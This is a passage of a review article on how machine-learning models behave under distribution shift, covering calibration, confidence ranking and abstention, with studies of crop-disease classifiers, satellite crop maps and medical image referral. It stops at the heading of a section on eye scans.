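# How deployed AI models should recognize and signal unfamiliar contexts

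## What does it mean for a model to be in an unfamiliar context and to signal it?

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, such as leaf photographs labeled with a disease or hospital records with a known outcome. People often then use it in different conditions, with another camera, other patients or another language. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use *distribution shift*. The *context* is the combination of place, population, language, season and instrument in which someone uses the model, and it is unfamiliar when the training data contained little that resembled it. Models tend to make more errors in unfamiliar contexts. These errors do more harm when users don't expect them, and users often don't, because the answers look the same as before and may come with the same high confidence.

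Crop disease classifiers can fail on photographs unlike those they were trained on. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,306 leaf photographs from the United States, taken in a laboratory against uniform backgrounds. On held-out PlantVillage photographs, the classifier reached a disease F1 score of 98.91%. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged here so that rare diseases count as much as common ones.) On PlantDoc, a small Indian collection of field photographs with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light, it scored 11.46%. It also mostly failed to identify the plant, with F1 for the crop falling from 99.39% to 23.29%. In *TinyCNN* (2026), another network's accuracy fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on PlantDoc, and maps of the image regions behind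 its predictions suggested that it had partly learned the laboratory background instead of the symptoms.

The two collections differ in how people took the pictures as well as in country. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) found a large drop in performance within one country. He trained and tested classifiers on three rice-leaf collections from Bangladesh, one shot in a studio and two in the field. Mean F1 was 0.719 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 0.436 when they did not. Some of that gap may come from weak models, because those trained on field pictures also did poorly on test pictures from their own collection. Still, whether the country has changed is a bad measure of how unfamiliar a context is.

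The problem is about as old as medical computing. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) made such failures a research problem for AI safety, with the example of speech recognizers that learn from clean recordings and then make highly confident mistakes on noisy ones. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain, or leave a case unanswered.

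### Four ways in which a context can differ

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts shifts by what changes in the relation between an input x, such as a photograph, and the right answer y.

Sometimes only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each answer for a given input, stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and a new camera or scanner is a common cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives hospital staff a checklist of such causes. Its supplement describes a model for finding hip fractures on X-rays that had come to depend on the make and model of the scanner. The model's performance fell markedly when researchers compared patients whose images matched on those features. Replacing a hospital's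 scanner could therefore make such a model fail even if none of the patients were unusual.

Label shift, which medical papers often call prevalence shift, is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the way each disease looks, P(x | y), stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain when that assumption is reasonable. A melanoma causes the appearance of the skin lesion, so melanoma can become more common without any change in how melanomas look. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The prior odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by the same factor. If the model gives a patient a 30% risk, or odds of 3:7, the correct risk at the new hospital is about 49%. The model still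 ranks patients correctly, but all its percentages are too low.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for detecting early cancer in the esophagus, lists two things besides the percentages that need care when prevalence changes: the rule that turns a score into a decision and the assessment of performance. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites a real-world example, in which chest X-ray models failed to generalize to hospitals with different rates of pneumonia.

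A third possibility is concept shift, where P(y | x) changes, so the same input comes to mean something else. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm from the software company Epic Systems because it was going off too often after Covid-19 changed what a fever indicated. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct, and hospitals had canceled routine operations, which left sicker people in the beds, so the increase shows a heavier burden on staff but not necessarily a higher error rate.

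Concept shift is the hardest of these to detect from the inputs, because the inputs may look ordinary. A feverish patient's chart in 2020 could match one from 2019 line for line. A new setting also usually provides few or no confirmed answers to check the model's predictions against. Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the assumption of a stable P(y | x) is untestable and can lead to silent failure.

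The right answer may also be missing from the model's list. PlantVillage covers 14 crops but not cassava, beans, cashew or banana, which all appear in the African collections that Nalwanga and colleagues assembled. A standard classifier splits all its probability among the labels it has, so one trained on PlantVillage must label a diseased cassava leaf as tomato, corn or another crop on its list. A pest new to a region raises the same problem. Low confidence sometimes reveals such cases, but how well it does so varies by place. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) tested night camera traps for crop-raiding animals in Japan and scored how well confidence separated unknown species from known ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The score was 0.964 in the Mie region and 0.663 in Wakayama, where the classifier also made the most errors on species it had labels for.

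Real contexts mix these changes. Paul's three rice collections differ in lighting, background and how often each disease occurs, and one standard repair failed on this mixture. The repair recalculates a network's internal averages from the new pictures, which should help if only the pictures have changed. It made ResNet50, a common network, worse in all six transfers between collections. Across the three networks he tried, the harm tended to be larger where the disease frequencies differed more, though he had only 18 comparisons. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) concludes more generally that whoever runs the system has to identify the type of shift as well as detect it, because methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the disease prevalence has changed.

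Distribution shift is a property of a whole body of data, whereas an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is a single input unlike those the model learned from. One can occur without the other. When a disease doubles in frequency, for example, every individual patient may still look familiar, so a check that examines inputs one at a time would miss the shift.

### Confidence, calibration and ranking

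A model's *confidence* is the probability it reports, or states in words, that its answer is right. In a classifier this is usually the largest of the probabilities it assigns to its labels. *Calibration* is agreement between reported confidence and the share of answers that are right: of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

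$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, B the number of groups, n_b the number of answers in group b, acc_b the share of those answers that are right, and conf_b the model's average confidence in them. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

*Ranking quality*, a different property, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence percentages, not their values.

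Ranking matters because most systems use a *threshold* to act on confidence. In the standard form, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the system accepts the model's answer if the confidence reaches the threshold; otherwise the model abstains. An abstained case that goes to a person is a *referral*. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *accepted-case error* is the error rate among those. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers accepted-case error. Where to set it depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral.

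Suppose a leaf-disease model answers 1,000 cases at home and 1,000 abroad, and reports only three levels of confidence.

| Reported confidence | Cases at home | Right at home | Cases abroad | Right abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 1,000 | 530 |

At home, the share of right answers in each row equals the reported confidence, so the model is perfectly calibrated and the ECE is 0. Abroad, the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the three rows are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.305. Average confidence falls only from 0.87 to 0.835, while accuracy falls from 87% to 53%.

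Now suppose the operators at home set the threshold at 0.90. Coverage there is 60%, and 30 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, an accepted-case error of 5%. Abroad, the same threshold gives 50% coverage, and 200 of the 500 accepted answers are wrong, an error of 40%. Someone who watched only coverage would see referrals rise modestly and might think the safeguard was working.

A local team could repair the calibration by collecting some confirmed diagnoses and replacing the three confidence levels with the true local accuracy rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The ECE abroad would then be 0, but the ranking of the cases would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.58, against 0.74 at home. With the threshold still at 0.90, the model would answer nothing. If the team lowered it to 0.55, the model would answer the same 500 cases with the same 40% error, and no other threshold would give a lower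 error rate. The repaired confidence levels would be accurate but of little use for choosing which answers to accept.

Rabanser and Papernot measure this shortfall against an ideal ordering that puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ordering, a model that is right in 53% of cases could answer up to 53% of them without a mistake. The invented model's accuracy is therefore 40 percentage points below the ideal when it answers 50% of cases abroad, compared with 5 points when it answers 60% at home. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibrating the scores does not change this gap if their order stays the same. In their experiments, which included tumor images from an unfamiliar hospital system, distribution shift widened the gap.

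Averages can also hide calibration errors that differ between places. If the team had pooled the 2,000 cases and recalibrated on all of them together, the top group would hold 1,100 cases with 870 right, and its new confidence would be 0.79. That is correct for the pool but 16 points too low at home and 19 points too high abroad. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) defines a version of ECE calculated separately for each class, to catch this sort of error between diseases. A team can do the same for each region or hospital, provided someone there has confirmed enough answers.

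### Ambiguous cases and missing experience

A model that identifies leaf diseases from photographs can report a confidence of 0.5 for two different reasons. Two diseases may look the same at an early stage, so more training photographs wouldn't help the model tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have seen too few leaves of this kind, and a few hundred more would resolve the uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Ambiguous cases require a different kind of information, such as a laboratory test.

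The prediction interval of ordinary linear regression, which Kompa and colleagues use as an illustration, contains both parts in one line:

$$\hat{y} \pm t^{*} s_y \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{(n-1)\,s_x^2}}$$

Here ŷ is the prediction, n the number of training examples, s_y the scatter of the data around the fitted line, x̄ and s_x the mean and spread of the training inputs, and t* a constant for the chosen level of certainty. The 1 under the root represents noise in the individual case and stays fixed, while the other two terms shrink as n grows. The last term also grows with the squared distance between the new input and the average training input, so the interval widens when x is unusual. This works only if the straight line still holds at that distance. An ordinary neural classifier's confidence has no such distance term, so it need not fall on a strange input, and the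 model can be very confident about a leaf unlike any in its training set.

For models without a simple formula for epistemic uncertainty, one can estimate it by retraining. Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease dataset, fitted a simple model to each, and compared the predictions for two patients. The patients' average risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the predictions had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other, whose result depended much more on which records happened to be in the training data. Reporting a single risk for each patient would have hidden this difference. Retraining can still miss errors that the models share. For example, models that all learned from the same laboratory photographs may agree with one another and all be wrong in the field.

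### Recognizing the context and telling someone

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues wrote that a model in a new setting should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second goal has two requirements. The system has to recognize that a case or context is unlike its training data, and that finding has to reach someone who can act on it. A phone app that calculates a confidence of 0.4 but displays only the name of the most likely disease may meet the first requirement, but it fails the second.

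During the pandemic, the sepsis alarm at Michigan neither recognized nor signaled that it was in an unfamiliar context. Nurses reported that it was going off too often, and the hospital paused it between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model built to do both. It checks whether a patient's data resemble what it has seen before, and it marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" instead of giving them a risk score. The label lets clinicians distinguish an unfamiliar patient from a low-risk one, which they could not do if the model simply gave no alert.

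Even when a system detects an unfamiliar context, its output can fail to signal this to users. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) includes a layer that scores how far users should trust the field outlines in each area. In the Beauce region of France, which the training data covered well, the default filter kept every outline. In the Arsi highlands of Ethiopia, outside the training data, the scores were uniformly low and the filter removed every outline. Someone who sees only the filtered map can't tell whether the area has no farms or its outlines were removed. Judged by eye, the removed outlines matched real smallholder fields, so the low scores correctly indicated missing training data but were a poor guide to whether the outlines were wrong.

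## Do crop models become less confident when the region, season or camera changes?

In the few studies that measured it, crop models' confidence usually fell in unfamiliar contexts, but by much less than their accuracy did. Most research on crop disease reports only accuracy, which shows how badly models can fail in those contexts but not whether their confidence also fell.

### Leaf photographs

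Researchers have known for a decade that models trained on laboratory photographs are less accurate on field photographs. In 2016 Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained deep networks on PlantVillage, a collection of laboratory leaf photographs, and reached over 99% accuracy. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia recount in *AgriPath* (2026) that the accuracy of such models fell to just above 31% on field images.

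Newer networks still do much worse on field pictures than on laboratory pictures. Mooraj and colleagues combined public collections covering 16 crops, marked every picture as laboratory or field, and trained seven models on the laboratory pictures alone. The models' F1 scores were between 89 and 98 on other laboratory pictures, but between 4 and 25 on field pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its diagnosis in words, scored highest on the field pictures. Every one of its answers named a valid crop and disease, so a reader could not tell from their form how often they were wrong.

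Models trained only on field pictures also scored much lower on unfamiliar pictures, with between 67 and 79 on field pictures but at most 21 on laboratory ones. Some diseases have few pictures of one kind, which may explain part of the drop both from laboratory to field and from field to laboratory.

More varied training data helps, but less than one might hope. Nalwanga and colleagues built a classifier that first identifies the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases. Trained on PlantVillage, it scored a disease F1 of 12.88% on PlantDoc, the Indian field collection. Training it on six collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania raised the score to 39.64%, but those six included other photographs from PlantDoc, so PlantDoc was no longer unfamiliar. Training on about 2,000 PlantDoc photographs alone gave 58.09%. The classifier trained with some 130,000 additional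 pictures from other collections scored lower, perhaps partly because it had more labels to choose from.

Unlike the previous two studies, Ergün, Okumus and colleagues (2026) measured confidence, in *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis*. They trained two small networks to tell healthy grape leaves from diseased ones, using a public collection of vineyard photographs, and tested them on 500 new photographs from the Black Sea region of Turkey. The better network was right 99.6% of the time on held-out photographs from the public collection, but only about 74% of the time on the Turkish ones. Always answering "healthy" would have been right 60% of the time on the Turkish photographs. The network's expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.287 on those photographs. At that accuracy, an error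 this large means its average confidence was still close to 100%.

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number, cut the ECE to 0.038. This is surprising, because Ergün and colleagues fitted the number on photographs from the public collection, where the network was nearly always right. One possible explanation is that very different raw scores can all produce percentages near 100. Suppose the score for the chosen answer leads the other by 22 on a familiar leaf and by 4 on a Turkish one. The network reports more than 98% for both. Dividing the scores by 4 gives 99.6% for the familiar leaf and 73% for the Turkish one. Whether a correction fitted in one region works in another would then depend on how much the leads shrink, and a test in one region can't show that they shrink by the right amount elsewhere. With two classes, the division also doesn't change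 how the cases rank by confidence.

### Photographs that farmers send

Ergün and colleagues took the Turkish pictures with a single high-end phone and discarded the ambiguous ones, but an advisory service has to handle whatever pictures farmers send. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.16 million photographs from FarmerChat, an advice service for smallholders that the organization Digital Green runs, mainly in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Farmers usually send a picture with no description, and it may show one leaf, a whole field, a hand or a farm animal.

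The current system has two stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o first runs ten checks on the picture, such as focus, lighting and whether it shows a plant. Pictures that pass go to Plantix, an outside diagnosis service that identifies the crop and its disease or pest. Plantix covers 81 crops and labels each answer "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Digital Green receives no numerical confidence scores and can't set a threshold at either stage.

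GPT-4o judged about 822,000 of the photographs and rejected 46.8% of them. About 834,000 photographs went to Plantix, including some rejected ones and many for which the system had recorded no verdict. Plantix named no crop for 27.0% of these. Both kinds of refusal varied greatly by country. (The shares without a crop name are calculated from the study's counts.)

| Country | Photographs submitted | Rejected before diagnosis | No crop named, among those diagnosed | Five commonest crops, share of named crops |
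|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 452,995 | 20.2% | 17% | 85.2% |
| Nigeria | 71,035 | 18.0% | 19% | 68.7% |
| Kenya | 237,241 | 18.3% | 27% | 60.3% |
| India | 389,597 | 45.0% | 46% | 45.0% |

Plantix named the crop in only about 30% of the photographs submitted in India, compared with 66% in Ethiopia. This may be partly because Indian farmers grow a wider range of crops. Wheat makes up half of the crops Plantix named in Ethiopia, while no crop exceeds 12% in India. Across the four countries, Plantix named the crop less often where crops were more varied. However, four countries is a small sample, and crop variety was measured only from photographs in which Plantix named a crop.

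A service can reject many photographs in an unfamiliar setting without recognizing which cases it would get wrong. The high rejection rate in India could mean that farmers there send more blurred or irrelevant photographs, or that GPT-4o wrongly rejects usable ones. Nobody has counted how many of the rejected photographs were usable. GPT-4o also does not always give the same result when run twice on the same photograph.

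The study's accuracy figures have a related weakness. The reference labels come mostly from a vote among five AI models, not from agronomists, so a high score mostly means agreement with those models. The five models often did not name a disease, so the photographs that have a reference diagnosis may be the easier ones.

The scoring also penalizes abstention, because Ganesh and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong. On the 7,636 photographs that the panel had diagnosed, DaViT-Base, an image classifier that always answers, scored highest at 73%. Plantix scored 43%, but it gave no diagnosis for 36% of the photographs. When it did give one, it agreed with the panel about 67% of the time. Accepting partial matches, such as "mosaic virus" for "cucumber mosaic virus", raises that figure to about 84%, but raises DaViT-Base's score only to 77%. Plantix's answers were therefore more accurate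 than DaViT-Base's only when partial matches counted, and even that lead could be due to Plantix answering mainly the easy cases.

Digital Green proposes to replace this system with one whose thresholds it can set, but no part of the replacement is in use yet. A small, cheap network would take over the quality check. Its developers trained it to copy GPT-4o's quality ratings, which it does with an F1 of 86.9%. If GPT-4o is too strict with Indian photographs, the network probably will be too.

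A classifier with a list of 110 crops would then mark a photograph as "unknown or unsupported" when its confidence falls below a threshold. This may miss some unlisted crops, just as confidence missed unknown animals in the Japanese camera traps. The developers have not yet calibrated the threshold against a target error rate. A wrong crop name can also lead to a wrong diagnosis, because the system then considers only diseases known to occur on that crop. It considers all 92 pests for every crop, since the same caterpillar can be found on many plants.

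The system would record why it rejected a picture, so that the farmer could be asked for a better one. An alternative design, which uses a smaller vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-4B) that the team fine-tuned on farmers' photographs, makes more specific requests. For example, when the model identifies possible fall armyworm in maize, its output can include a request for a close-up of the inside of the whorl, where larvae would be visible. In a test on 10,335 photographs, the model requested more information like this in 57.5% of cases. It also did so in 52.5% of the 2,452 cases where it had named both the crop and the problem correctly, so a request is a poor sign that the diagnosis is wrong. Many of the requests may still be sensible, because an agronomist might want the same close-up before recommending a treatment, but farmers would have to take a second photograph in more than half of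 cases.

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a crop insurance system in Kenya with an adjustable threshold. The design starts from the fact that a farmer loses the payout when damage is missed, while a false alarm leads only to a review. A first network estimates the probability that maize in a photograph is damaged. If that probability reaches the threshold, the photograph goes to a second network, which distinguishes drought from weeds. At a threshold of 0.5, the system missed 2.6% of damaged plots and skipped the second network for 13.2% of photographs. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increased those figures to 7.1% and 22.6%.

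When Hagbe and colleagues degraded the pictures with noise, blur or color shifts, the first network passed more of them to the second. That is the safer way to fail, but the second network always received clean copies, whereas a farmer's blurred photograph would be blurred for both. All the pictures came from Kenya, and photographs of one plot may appear in both training and test data, so the error rates might not hold even on new Kenyan farms.

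### Satellite maps made from the wrong dates

Many crops look alike from space on any single day, so crop-mapping models use images from several dates to track how fields change as crops grow. This makes them sensitive to season as well as place. NASA and IBM trained one widely used model, Prithvi-EO-2.0, on satellite images from around the world. The released crop-mapping version learned its 13 labels, such as corn, winter wheat and open water, from about 5,000 samples in the United States. It takes images from three dates and labels each 30-meter square.

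Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, applied this model without changes to 37 areas in 12 countries and compared its output with national or continental crop maps. Mean accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe. The reference maps are imperfect (the European one is about 80% accurate), and the ranking depends on the measure. Europe scored higher than Canada, where a few kinds of land cover dominate the scenes, on F1, which gives rare crops the same weight as common ones.

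The researchers then ran the model twice for the same year in each of eight places, once with dates that matched the local growing season and once with dates that did not. Each pair of numbers below gives the in-season result first.

| Place | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
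| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.90 → 1.21 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 1.14 → 1.32 |

The worst result came from Illinois, even though all the labeled training data came from the United States. With the wrong dates, accuracy in Illinois was lower than at any European site in the main test. On average across the eight places, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points and confidence fell by 7.

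The errors were concentrated among crops. Images from outside the growing season don't show the changes that distinguish one crop from another, and the model's F1 for crops fell to between 12% and 19% of its in-season value. For forest, water, buildings and other land cover, which a single image can often identify, F1 was between 66% and 93% of its in-season value. The model still had to divide its probability among the same 13 labels. At Kearney it labeled 39% of the area "other", up from less than 1%, with an average confidence of 0.77, and essentially none of those labels were right. Across the eight places, squares labeled wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.5 covered between 12% and 51% of the map.

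The model could not directly detect the mistake because the researchers ran it as its developers had fine-tuned it, without the dates or location as inputs. But the person who orders the map knows the dates, and comparing them with a local crop calendar would catch this failure before the model runs, without an uncertainty estimate.

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the decline between continents comes from badly timed images rather than distance. The eight pairs show that bad timing can do that much harm, but not how much of the European result it explains. Place seems to matter too, since the two European places in the table reached only 0.43 and 0.56 with well-timed images, compared with 0.84 and 0.76 at the two best American ones.

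A user who can't fix the dates could use broader labels. Merging three pairs of labels that the model often confused, such as forest with wetlands, raised accuracy by 8.4 points on average and by 19 points in Canada. The improvement is partly automatic, because merging labels can never lower accuracy. The resulting map contains less information, but it may still be more useful than a detailed map that is mostly wrong.

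### Did dropout detect the wrong season?

The last column of the table comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while randomly switching off parts of the network. Kolluru and colleagues made 20 such predictions for each map, averaged the probabilities and calculated their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the 13 labels. Entropy was higher with the wrong dates in all eight places, while they report that ordinary confidence failed to flag the problem in seven of them. They attribute this to dropout capturing some of the epistemic uncertainty that ordinary confidence leaves out.

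The comparison favors dropout less than it seems to, because it uses different standards for the two measures. Entropy passed if it rose at all, while confidence failed if it fell too little to keep its calibration error from growing. Confidence fell in all eight places, so it would also have met the standard used for entropy.

Dropout's contribution is also unclear. The released model allows dropout only in the final layers, and a single prediction with dropout gave the same label as the ordinary prediction for at least 98% of the map. When repeated predictions differ so little, most of the entropy probably comes from the ordinary probabilities. Entropy may simply be somewhat more sensitive than top-label confidence, since it also changes when probability moves among the other labels.

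Users rarely have a well-timed map of the same place for comparison, so they would need one cut-off that works everywhere. No such cut-off exists in these data, because entropy was higher at Dimmitt with the right dates (1.26) than at Kearney with the wrong ones (0.76). If one picks a mistimed map and a well-timed map at random from the table, the mistimed one has higher entropy 78% of the time and lower confidence 75% of the time. With only eight places, the difference between those percentages is not meaningful.

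### Clouds, sensor noise and blur

Kolluru and colleagues also added artificial clouds to Prithvi's images. The maps stayed reliable when clouds covered less than 15% of the scene and became unreliable above 25%. For this test, the researchers reported accuracy but not confidence, as is typical of the field. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite images and found none that reported a measure of calibration.

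They then measured it themselves for 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for another program to use. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder, which they kept fixed. They added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over four collections of labeled scenes.

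| Test images | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Clouds, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Clouds, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. At level 5, clouds cover the entire image and leave little to classify, yet the models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy by a wide margin. The encoders' ranking by ECE on undamaged images was almost unrelated to their ranking on cloudy ones, so good calibration on undamaged images did not predict good calibration on cloudy ones.

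Encoders trained on satellite images were no more accurate on damaged images than those trained on ordinary photographs, and they were more overconfident at every level of damage. The numbers that the satellite encoders produce changed less as the image deteriorated. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this explains the overconfidence, because the classifier that uses those numbers received little sign of the damage. About 14% of the satellite encoders' test cases combined an unusually large change in those numbers, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders. The link is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its numbers also changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all by this measure. The two groups also differ in size and design, so the kind of training image may not be the cause.

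The study also tested abstention. On undamaged images, leaving out the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. As the damage grew, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders under heavy noise, abstaining slightly lowered accuracy. The gain shrank partly because of arithmetic. Even if every discarded answer is wrong, discarding 10% of cases can raise an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.93 at best, and an accuracy of 0.15 only to 0.17. When almost every answer is wrong, a system has to abstain on far more than a tenth of its cases to be accurate on the rest.

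However, the shortfall from the ideal ordering, averaged over every possible threshold, also grew, from 0.04 on undamaged images to 0.19 under level 3 clouds. Given the average accuracies, a random ordering would have a shortfall of roughly 0.15 on undamaged images and 0.37 under the clouds. Confidence had therefore become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it was still better than chance.

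Three common remedies did little to restore calibration. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on undamaged images, as a developer normally would before release. Under level 3 clouds, the satellite encoders' ECE was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it, whereas scaling had greatly improved calibration on grape leaves. A likely reason is that the satellite classifiers were already well calibrated on undamaged images, so there was little to correct when the scaling was fitted.

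An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, here five classifiers on the same encoder. Ensembles helped some encoders moderately but left large errors. With a smaller version of Prithvi, they slightly reduced the ECE under level 3 clouds but increased it under level 5. A Gaussian-process classifier, which keeps a range of plausible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on undamaged images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A classifier that is less confident on all images would tend to show both effects, so the improvement under cloud may not mean that the classifier recognized the damage.

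### Why the satellite studies reach different conclusions

In both studies, the model's ordinary confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Kolluru and colleagues found that mistimed images lowered accuracy by 27 points and confidence by 7. Lehmann and colleagues found that level 3 clouds lowered accuracy by about 50 points and confidence, judging from the calibration errors, by about 15. The studies differ on remedies. Kolluru and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary confidence with dropout or ensemble estimates wherever images might be mistimed, while Lehmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles and other common remedies don't solve the problem.

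The two studies differ most in how they tested uncertainty estimates. Kolluru and colleagues tested whether average entropy over a whole map was higher than for a well-timed map of the same place, while Lehmann and colleagues tested whether confidence matched accuracy. An estimate can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The ensembles might also have passed if they had only needed to show somewhat more uncertainty under clouds, and dropout might have failed if Kolluru and colleagues had tested whether entropy was higher in the squares the model got wrong.

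The two studies also tested different conditions. The mistimed images were real and clear, so they still contained information, which the model misread. The clouds were simulated, and thick cloud removes the information. Lehmann and colleagues tested their remedies only on labels for whole scenes, not on crop maps. They did not try dropout, and they did not adjust the encoders to the task, which might change the results. In both studies, the uncertainty estimates came from the last part of the network. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar field nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, repeating or averaging the final step can't reveal the difference.

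The disagreement is therefore mostly about untested combinations. Settling it would require comparing how well ordinary confidence, entropy with and without dropout, and ensembles separate right labels from wrong ones on the same mistimed maps. So far, the evidence for preferring dropout to ordinary confidence in crop mapping comes from eight pairs of maps in which both measures moved in the right direction.

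## Do medical image models refer the right patients at a new hospital or with a new scanner?

Some models do, but others accept cases they should refer. Crop models became somewhat less confident in unfamiliar contexts, but a hospital needs confidence to drop on the scans that the model gets wrong, so that a clinician can read those instead. In several studies, referring the least certain scans made the model's remaining answers more accurate on unfamiliar images. In others, it didn't help, or it left more missed disease among the accepted scans than referring scans at random would have.

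Researchers test referral in roughly the same way each time. The model gives each scan a probability p of disease, and the researchers turn p into an uncertainty score, usually the entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the model is certain. With only two possible answers, it ranks the scans in the same order as ordinary confidence. The researchers set aside the most uncertain share, say 20%, as if for a clinician to read, and measure performance on the rest. Repeating this for every share gives a curve. The curve rises if the model gets the uncertain scans wrong, and would stay flat on average if the scans were set aside at random.

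The researchers have all the scans from the new site before they choose, so they can refer exactly 20% of patients. Referral is harder in a real clinic, which sees patients one at a time and needs a threshold. A threshold set at the old hospital may lead to far more or far fewer referrals at the new one.

### From American to Indian eyes

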